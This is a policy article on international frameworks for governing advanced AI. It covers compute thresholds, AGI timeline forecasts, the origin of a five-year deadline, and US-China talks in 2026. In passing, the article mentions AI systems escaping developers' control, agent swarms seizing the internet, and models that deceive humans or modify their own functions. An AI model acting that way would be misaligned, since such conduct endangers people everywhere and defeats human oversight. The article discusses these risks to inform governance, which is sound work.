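# Foreign policy frameworks for advanced AI and the five-year timeline for building them

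## What is a foreign policy framework for advanced AI?

A foreign policy framework for advanced AI is a set of rules, institutions and channels through which states deal with one another over the most capable AI systems. It may or may not be legally binding. Civil aviation and chemical weapons have such frameworks, each of which took decades to build. Advanced AI has only fragments of one: joint statements, voluntary promises by companies, the results of the 2026 meetings between the American and Chinese presidents, and export rules that each government writes for itself. Some researchers, legislators and company heads want a much fuller framework, and some of them say that about five years remain to build it.

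### The terms, and a trap in official American usage

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, present and expected. Unlike single-task programs, these systems can write software, draft a contract and help plan an experiment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman set the bar much higher, taking AGI to be the point at which AI outperforms people at any given task.

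Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the word generally refers to a theoretical system beyond AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as a system that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has since drafted a treaty to stop such systems.

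The US government now uses a nearly identical term, "Super Intelligence", for everything that federal law defines as artificial intelligence. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Section 3 gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows, that definition covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This includes a bank's credit-scoring model and a program that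 suggests films.

The order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's law firm briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026). It gives the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Around the same time, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, would soon mandate use of the term "super intelligence". Neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

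American politicians used "superintelligence" in both senses on consecutive days. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that whoever wins it wins. On 23 September, Roll Call reported, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Trump meant the whole AI industry, while Sanders and Casar meant a class of machine that does not yet exist. An American official who speaks of a "super intelligence" agreement may therefore mean an agreement about chatbots.

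### Why one country cannot settle the matter alone

A trained model is a file that is easy to copy, so a model released in one country can help a criminal in another break into a network or design a weapon. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm people everywhere. Governments and companies that fear a rival will build advanced AI first have reason to skimp on the testing that might catch either problem. A state with a long lead in AI might also gain a military and economic advantage that no other state could match.

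Experts disagree about how much weight each of these deserves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon, and human extinction as the likely result. Bremmer and Suleyman called the same danger "admittedly speculative". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named a member. It is the closest thing the field has to an official scientific view, and it concluded that the trajectory of general-purpose AI remains "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). States would have to negotiate without an agreed estimate of the danger, whereas negotiators on ozone or nuclear weapons had at least a rough one.

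National borders also limit what domestic law can do. Casar said that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to pause too.

### What states can sign

The table lists international instruments from least to most binding, with an example from outside AI for each.

| Instrument | What a state takes on | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
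| Shared statement | A political position, with no legal duty | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which the UN General Assembly adopted as a common standard and not as a treaty |
| Confidence-building measure | A channel or a habit of advance notice that lowers the risk of misunderstanding and limits nothing a state may build | The hotline between Washington and Moscow (1963), which the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis |
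| Common technical standards | A shared way of measuring or testing, which each state then writes into its own rules | The Basel Accord (1988), in which central bankers agreed how much capital large banks should hold |
| Framework convention with later protocols | A binding duty to cooperate, with the hard numbers left for later | The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985), which set no limits; the Montreal Protocol (1987) added the cuts |
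| Treaty with limits and inspections | Binding bans or ceilings, and foreign inspectors on its soil | The Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997), whose members destroy their stocks and admit inspectors |

A stricter instrument is not always more effective. The Basel Accord had no legal force of its own, but banking regulators well beyond the original group adopted it. Something similar could happen with AI. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter expects that such commitments may become more binding over time, because buyers may write them into contracts, courts may treat them as the measure of reasonable care, and a company that breaks its public commitments may face a claim for deception. However,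 all of these mechanisms depend on a domestic legal system. There is usually no court that can make promises between states binding in the same way, so a loose international promise tends to last only as long as the parties find it convenient.

Some proposals concern an institution to run the rules, but they differ on what it should do. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* reports that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, wanted a research body like CERN, the European centre where governments pool money for particle physics, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nabil would have existing UN bodies work on voluntary frameworks and technical standards rather than create a single world agency of either kind, because he thinks governments roughly agree on what a nuclear danger is but not on what an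 AI danger is. He cites the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Although it was nonbinding, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and China abstained.

### Who holds the levers

Frontier developers are the companies or state laboratories that train the most capable models of their time. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that, outside China, a handful of these developers decided what AI models could do and who could access them, and would continue to do so for at least the next few years whatever policymakers did. The American record since then fits that forecast fairly well. Six companies voluntarily accepted the White House accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that AI companies should sign international agreements alongside states. Traditionally, states sign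 and then compel their own firms to comply, which is how the ban on chemical weapons applies to private chemical plants.

The power to compel AI developers in this way lies mostly with two governments, the United States and China. Each can license, inspect or stop the leading developers on its own soil, and no one else can do it for them. China may find this easier, since it has, in Bremmer and Suleyman's words, "integrated its tech companies into the fabric of the state." The United States can also use export controls, the national rules on which chips, machines or models may go abroad.

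A few other states have more influence over AI than their own AI industries would give them, because they help make the chips. Nvidia designs the processors that most developers want, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan provides other equipment and materials. A rule that relies on controlling chips needs these governments to cooperate, or at least acquiesce.

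Most countries have neither the money nor the know-how to compete, and their access to frontier AI depends on their relations with a few rich companies and states. Middle powers such as Germany, Canada, India and Singapore have some influence in AI or diplomacy, but none of them can stop a frontier developer alone.

### Training compute as a handle for rules

Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

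training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) that trains on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would cover systems above 10²⁵ operations, so the model in the example would fall just below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose a systemic risk.

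Regulators like the idea because training on this scale requires many chips, which inspectors can count in a way that they can't count ideas or copies of a file. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 of the chips need about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations. A good laptop would need tens of thousands of years. Training on this scale therefore takes a large building, a heavy supply of electricity and thousands of parts from very few suppliers, and the developer knows the approximate number of operations before it begins.

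Nabil doubts that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to the one in nuclear technology, because the scarce inputs are often digital, such as data, models and algorithms. He is largely right about running or adapting a finished model. Bremmer and Suleyman likewise point out that running a trained model takes far fewer chips than creating it. His objection is weaker for training frontier models, which still takes many thousands of advanced chips.

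A more serious problem is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and within three years open-source teams had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Each year, therefore, more capable systems fall below a fixed compute threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a measure of training compute does not count. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of compute governance among its open research questions, although the halt it advocates would rely heavily on controlling chips.

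### Rules on use and rules on capability

Rules on AI can govern what people do with a system or how companies develop it, and the strictest development rules limit how capable a system may become.

The Trump administration prefers to act on how AI is used. In an earlier executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". At the UN Security Council on 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. He pointed to law enforcement tools against harmful uses, model testing and cooperation on cybersecurity.

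Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity, and it would direct a new federal department to seek international agreements with the same aim. The bill has not left committee, and Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

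Many policies fall between these positions. Under the White House accord, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities during training and have outsiders check the controls, which regulates development without capping it. Export controls are an even odder case, because they restrict what a rival can build but not what the state imposing them can build.

Ceilings are much harder to write than rules on use. A prosecutor can point to a fraud or a break-in after it has happened, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling must judge a machine before it has done anything and decide how much improvement, across how many abilities, is too much. In the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause depends on compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. The ban extends to "precursor" traits, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's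 own functions. Read literally, the deception clause could cover models already on sale.

The choice between the two kinds of rule depends largely on which danger a government fears most. Rules on use are a natural answer to misuse, and a leading state can accept them without giving up its lead. They do little about loss of control, which can happen without a wrongdoer to prosecute. A ceiling does address loss of control, but it requires the leading state to stop and the trailing state to believe that it has.

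## Where does the five-year deadline come from, and is it well founded?

No single person came up with the five-year figure. No government appears to have adopted it, and the well-known people credited with it did not propose a treaty with a five-year deadline. Only a handful of remarks are on record, most from 2023 and most giving a range of five to ten years. They were mainly predictions of when AI would become dangerous, rather than deadlines for finishing negotiations.

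### Who said five years, and about what

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, spoke to The Economist for more than eight hours in late April 2023. In the transcript, *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), the interviewer asked how much time remained. Kissinger answered "probably not enough to give a perfect answer" and added that technology, in combination with other factors, would become more and more dangerous within five years. The interviewer later gave the longer range, describing "five to 10 years" as the horizon they had been using, and calculated that five years led to 2028, and Kissinger did not object.

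Most of the conversation was about avoiding a war between the United States and China, with Taiwan as the most likely cause. Kissinger's proposals were modest. Each president would appoint a small group of advisers with quick access to their counterparts, the presidents would meet once or twice a year, and the two sides would take "baby steps towards arms control" by showing each other some material on new capabilities. These confidence-building measures could start within months.

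Other outlets shortened the range when they repeated it. The Asia Business Daily's *Kissinger* gave the time until a world war as "Within 5 Years" in its headline but as five to ten years in its text.

The same thing happened to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, after he spoke at an Axios event on 28 November 2023. According to MeriTalk, he said that the world took about 18 years after Hiroshima to reach a treaty on nuclear tests, and that with AI "we don't have that kind of time". Separately, he said that computers might begin to set their own objectives in five to ten years, although he knew people who expected it in two to four. He did not combine these claims into a deadline for a treaty. He recommended a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to give policymakers accurate information. Axios reported the danger as five to ten years away. The Hill's *AI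 could endanger humanity in 5 years* gave the full range only in its text, and Al-Sibai's article had a similar headline, *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*.

Mustafa Suleyman, the AI executive who wrote with Ian Bremmer in 2023, came closest to attaching five years to a policy decision. He told TIME that year that AI development would need some kind of pause before AGI, but that the time had not yet come. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, he told reporters that he did not rule out a pause and that the question would need serious consideration at some point in the next five years or so. The UK government's summary of the summit's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), also listed greater restrictions, "or potentially even a pause", among the steps that might be suitable. Suleyman's claim that a pause will need consideration within about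 five years is much weaker than a claim that states must sign an agreement by then.

By December 2025 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division. He told Bloomberg (2025) that he saw no sign of systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, and that people in the field expected such capabilities in "the next five years — maybe 10 years".

Two years later, the estimate was still five years. Five years from 2023 is 2028, five years from Suleyman's Bloomberg interview is 2030, and five years from late 2026 is 2031. Schmidt had noticed an earlier case in which the estimate for machines that set their own goals had always been 20 years, until it suddenly dropped to ten or less. An estimate that stays at five years as time passes amounts to saying "soon", which isn't much use to a negotiator who has to plan backwards from a date. The 2023 remarks support, at most, a window from about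 2028 to 2033.

A proper case for a deadline needs three claims: AGI may arrive around 2030, rules are easier to make before any state holds a decisive lead, and states can monitor one another's AI work only while training needs huge, visible sites. If all three are true, a framework should be in place by about the end of the decade. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, so they need separate tests.

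### Will AGI arrive around 2030?

The best-known forecast for 2030 comes from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. In May 2026 he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He admitted that he had chosen provocative language to make governments and economists prepare. His forecast is also less firm than the headline date suggests, because at Davos four months earlier he had stood by a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

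Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared the stage with him and expected it sooner. OpenAI also expects it sooner, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) the company set itself a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines many volunteers' predictions, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. The panel of experts surveyed for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave much later dates.

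| Forecaster | Date | What has to exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (January 2026) | 2026 or 2027, or not much later | A model that can do everything a person could do at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | March 2028, as a target | An automated AI researcher, which may fall well short of AGI |
| Metaculus, weaker question (July 2026) | August 2028 | One system that passes a short list of tests, including school mathematics and an old video game |
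| Hassabis (May 2026) | About 2030, possibly 2029 | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain |
| Metaculus, stronger question (July 2026) | October 2032 | A system that also passes a long adversarial conversation test and can direct a robot to assemble a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert (spring 2026) | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

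The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. But Hassabis and the median expert both describe something close to full human ability in mental work, so the twenty-year gap between their forecasts comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will improve.

Amodei argued at Davos that models that are good at writing code and doing AI research will help build the next generation of models, which will be better at both. He conceded that AI cannot speed up every part of the process, such as manufacturing chips and waiting for training runs to finish, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer than a few years. Hassabis replied that code and mathematics are unusually easy to automate because a machine can check the answer, whereas checking a prediction about a new chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment. He also thought that existing systems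 could not come up with a good question or hypothesis, which he considers the highest level of scientific creativity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures and wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues, uses AI revenue to estimate when AGI will arrive. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he values automating the whole economy at about $40 trillion a year and argues that AGI would arrive when AI revenue was still well below that. If OpenAI's revenue kept roughly tripling each year, it would reach the level he associates with AGI by the early 2030s.

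The extrapolation is weak evidence because it assumes a pace of growth that companies almost never sustain for so long. Kokotajlo makes a better point when he notes that sceptics have repeatedly named barriers they said would stop deep learning, and that developers got past each one within a couple of years.

It is hard to know whom to believe. Heads of AI companies see systems that nobody else has seen, but they also raise money on the promise of future systems. The institute's panel has less at stake, but the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The argument for a deadline works even if AGI is unlikely by 2030, as long as the chance is large enough to plan for. A median forecast of 2050 does not rule out such a chance. The first step of the argument therefore holds as a claim about the risk of AGI by 2030,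 but not as a prediction that it will arrive by then.

### Are rules easier to make before anyone leads?

The second step depends on uncertainty about who will win. While neither the United States nor China knows which will be ahead in ten years, each can accept limits to protect itself in case it loses. Once one is far ahead, it gives up more by stopping, and the other has less to offer in return. Reif, a former president of MIT, makes this argument from the American side, saying that if China surges ahead before the two countries agree on a framework, its leaders may choose to set the global terms alone.

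By this reasoning, it may already be late for an easy bargain. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). This isn't the same as a decisive lead, because a country with fewer chips can use them more efficiently or copy what others have done. But a government with a five-to-one advantage may well believe that it is winning, and that belief is enough to make it reluctant to bargain.

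Nuclear history only partly fits the step. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. Rough equality seems to have mattered more than acting early, which suggests that countries can still reach an agreement after missing an early chance.

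Whether the chance to negotiate would return with AI depends on whether a lead in AI helps its owner extend that lead. An AI system that does AI research could widen its owner's lead month by month, whereas the United States could not use its bombs to design better ones. Hassabis said in May that systems were not yet improving on their own, and described what he saw as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. If self-improvement goes no further than that, the trailing state can probably catch up and negotiations can resume later. If systems start to improve on their own, there may be no second chance to negotiate. The second step is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on the same disputed forecast as the first.

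Uncertainty about who will win can also make a deal less likely, since each side may prefer to gamble on winning. At Davos, Amodei said a slower timeline like Hassabis's would be better for the world, but both men thought geopolitical competition was an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

### How long will training stay visible?

The third step is the only one that can be worked out in numbers. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. If it falls by a factor of *r* a year, then after *t* years a run that once took C₀ operations takes

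C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of nearly threefold a year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, which corresponds to an annual fall of between about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. They measured how well models predict text, which may not track the ability to design a pathogen or break into a network, and their data end before developers began training models to reason at length. A sixfold annual fall is therefore not absurd, though it lies just outside their interval.

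The table applies three rates to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes Nvidia H100 chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for three months and draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Cut after five years | Compute then needed | Chips for three months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (today) | – | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1.8-fold | 19-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 1,700 | 2.4 megawatts |
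| 3-fold | 243-fold | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | about 130 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 6-fold | 7,776-fold | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 4 | 6 kilowatts |

In the first row, inspectors are looking for a large industrial site. At the threefold rate, they are looking for a room with 17 servers, and at the sixfold rate, for half of one server, which uses about as much power as a couple of kitchen ovens. Better chips would reduce these numbers further. The range is so wide that nobody can say whether monitoring a given capability will still work in five years.

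A fixed compute threshold fails sooner than that. The Sanders–Casar bill and the EU's AI Act both set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below that threshold in just under four years at the slow rate, about two years at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate.

However, the largest training runs are also growing. The compute used to train AI systems grew by a factor of 55 million in a decade, or nearly sixfold a year, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). Another five years at that pace would take a 10²⁶ run to about 7 × 10²⁹, though money and electricity will probably run short first. Even much slower growth would make the largest runs bigger and easier to find. Inspectors who want to know who is building the world's most capable system will therefore have large training runs to look for for a long time. Everyone else will be harder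 to track, because they can reach last year's frontier with less and less equipment.

So the monitoring window does not close on a particular date. It starts to close when somebody first trains a system that is dangerous enough to control. Suppose that this takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that inspectors can reliably find runs above 10²⁵. The time they have is

t = log(10²⁸ / 10²⁵) / log r,

which comes to about 12 years at the slow rate, six at the threefold rate and four at the sixfold rate. If the dangerous system needs only 10²⁶, they have between 15 months and four years. An agreement that also restricted research into better training methods might slow the fall, but it would have to police ideas as well as buildings. The third step gives a good reason to hurry, and no particular reason to choose five years.

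### Why five years may be too long

Several insiders now talk about periods much shorter than five years. Hassabis said in the summer of 2026 that open-source models could have today's AI-driven cyber capabilities, and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats, within 18 months (around the start of 2028), according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He wanted his proposed standards body to begin work before the end of 2026.

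His warning is a serious problem for a five-year plan because it concerns open models, which anyone can download. No later treaty can recall the copies, and monitoring training sites helps only if it begins before the release. A framework that takes effect in 2031 could be three years too late to address misuse of open models, even if AGI never comes.

Amodei gave a still shorter period in his September 2026 essay. According to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, he thought it plausible that a swarm of AI agents could seize the internet in as little as six months to a year unless developers put more into safeguards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told CNN that the risk might rise sharply as early as 2027 or 2028, once AI can do AI research on its own. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk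 of Unaligned AI*, he later told Fox News that some in the field thought this could happen in six months.

These statements deserve attention, but they are weaker than they sound. Amodei says only that the outcome is plausible, and only under certain conditions. Coxon's six-month figure is a report of what unnamed colleagues believe. The horizons also vary with the harm being forecast. The Korea Times, for example, cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years. Five years can therefore be made to look too long or too short, depending on which forecast is chosen.

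Another group rejects working to a fixed date, because policy affects when superintelligence arrives. A plan published in July 2026 recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that development takes "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", as co-author Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). On this view, five years is too short to build the frameworks, and governments should slow development to give themselves more time. But they would first have to agree on the slowdown, and do so quickly.

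### What a wrong date would cost

A deadline can also do harm if the forecast behind it is wrong. Suppose campaigners persuade governments to act by 2031, but AI that year is useful, disruptive and nowhere near AGI. Fewer people would listen to the next warning, even if it were correct. In his UN speech in September 2026, Trump was already likening people who raise concerns about AI to those who warn about climate change, according to The Indian Express.

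Haste could also produce bad rules. In May 2023, six months before he called for global regulation, Schmidt argued that companies should set the guardrails themselves because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). That view suited his interests as a former Google executive, and it underrates regulators who hire engineers, but he had a point about timing. A treaty drafted in 2023 would probably have relied on a fixed training threshold and said little about agents that act on the internet for days. Treaties are slow to amend, so such a mistake could last for years. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, when it is easy to change, and become clear only once it is hard to change.

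The usual reply is that preparation is worth its cost even if the forecast is probably wrong. Some invented but cautious numbers show how this works. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI within five years, a 10 per cent chance that it then causes a disaster costing a year of world output (about $110 trillion), and that preparation reduces the expected damage by only 1 per cent. The expected benefit is

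0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × $110 trillion = $11 billion.

That would justify spending $5 billion over five years on training inspectors, testing verification methods and setting up incident channels, but not if any one of the three probabilities were ten times smaller. However, a disaster that killed a large part of humanity would do far more damage than the loss of a year's output, so most people who take that possibility seriously will readily agree that preparation is worthwhile.

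The calculation does not justify halting frontier development, which would mean giving up medicines, scientific results and economic growth that may be worth trillions of dollars. A halt would be justified only at much higher probabilities. Suleyman was willing to accept some slowdown in 2023, when he said that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than delay regulation, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). Whether he was right depends on how much innovation is lost, which he did not estimate.

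*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* acknowledges that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and recommends a conditional treaty intended to work without a predicted date. States would negotiate it now, but its limits would apply only when a serious threat, such as loss of control, came too close. A sceptic who expects AGI in 2050 would give up little by signing, since they would expect the limits not to apply for decades.

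The weak point of a conditional treaty is its trigger, because somebody has to recognise that the threat has come close, and the leading state has to accept that finding when it has most to lose by stopping. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rejects waiting, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. That worry is reasonable, since the test for the trigger does not yet exist. A conditional treaty would need agreed measurements of dangerous capabilities, people whom both governments trust to carry them out, and access to the systems before release. These take years to set up, so even governments that prefer a trigger to a deadline would have to start well before they knew whether they needed them.

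## What have governments agreed so far?

Governments have agreed to talk about advanced AI and to warn one another when something goes badly wrong, and some have said in general terms that people should stay in charge of weapons. The main powers have not accepted any international limit on how capable a system their developers may build. Most of the recent record comes from the United States and China, whose presidents met three times in 2026. Much of that record is a few lines in each government's summary of a meeting, and the two summaries don't always match.

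### The first promises, 2023 and 2024

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on identifying the risks, but set no deadlines. The declaration's most lasting result is probably the International AI Safety Report, which the participants agreed to support. Its second edition came out in 2026.

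The summits continued, but safety became less central to them. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Officials still meet every year or so, but the summits have no way to enforce what the signatories agreed to at Bletchley.

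American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China seems to have treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel on security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The talks produced no joint statement, and the channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to how the Americans had staffed the channel.

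In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the statement in its published summary of the meeting. Two months earlier, about 60 countries had endorsed a document on military AI with similar wording at a conference in Seoul, but China had declined to. China may have preferred to make the commitment to the United States because that was the one country it wanted the same commitment from.

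Both countries could easily agree to the Lima understanding, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine order a nuclear strike. It does not cover the systems used to warn a president of an attack. If AI software wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human could still make the final decision based on false information. Even so, ahead of the 2026 talks, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

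### Three summits and two sets of accounts

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The table compares what each government reported about AI.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A fact sheet mainly about economic ties | The presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI | Spokesperson's announcement |
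| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents | Separate written summaries with nearly the same wording |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control | Television interview on the American side, written summary on the Chinese side |

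As far as the public record shows, the presidents signed no joint text on AI at any of the three meetings. The best evidence of an agreement is therefore that both governments describe it in the same way, since one may report an agreement that the other does not affirm. This happened with arms control after the May summit. The White House said that the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

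### Beijing: an agreement to hold talks

China announced the May summit's result on AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 19 May that the Chinese and US presidents had discussed AI constructively and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

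In July, Reuters reported that talks would take place in September, about four months after the promise and before Xi's visit to Washington. They would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Before those talks, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met informally with China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina. Both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies around the time of that meeting, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

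The September talks took place in New York on the weekend before the Washington summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, talked for about eight hours, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. They discussed how to notify each other about AI incidents. The Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive and said they were part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

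Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, whereas Bessent and He lead the new ones. Both have direct access to their presidents and they meet often, which probably explains why the AI talks moved faster once they took over. However, they also negotiate over tariffs and soybeans. The trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, has been extended by only two months, and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would also be fighting over trade. The new channel could also depend as heavily on its current staff as the old one did.

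### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

The Washington summit produced the most specific commitments so far. In a fact sheet late on 25 September, the White House said that the United States and China had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match almost clause for clause. Officials had evidently worked on the wording together, which makes these commitments much firmer evidence of agreement than a remark by one side.

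The remaining differences are small ones of wording. The American text put the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text put it "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China called it the AI Dialogue. The White House also said that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. China kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own statements. The different terms do no harm while the two sides are only talking, but a future text that limited "super intelligence" would need a definition that both governments accepted.

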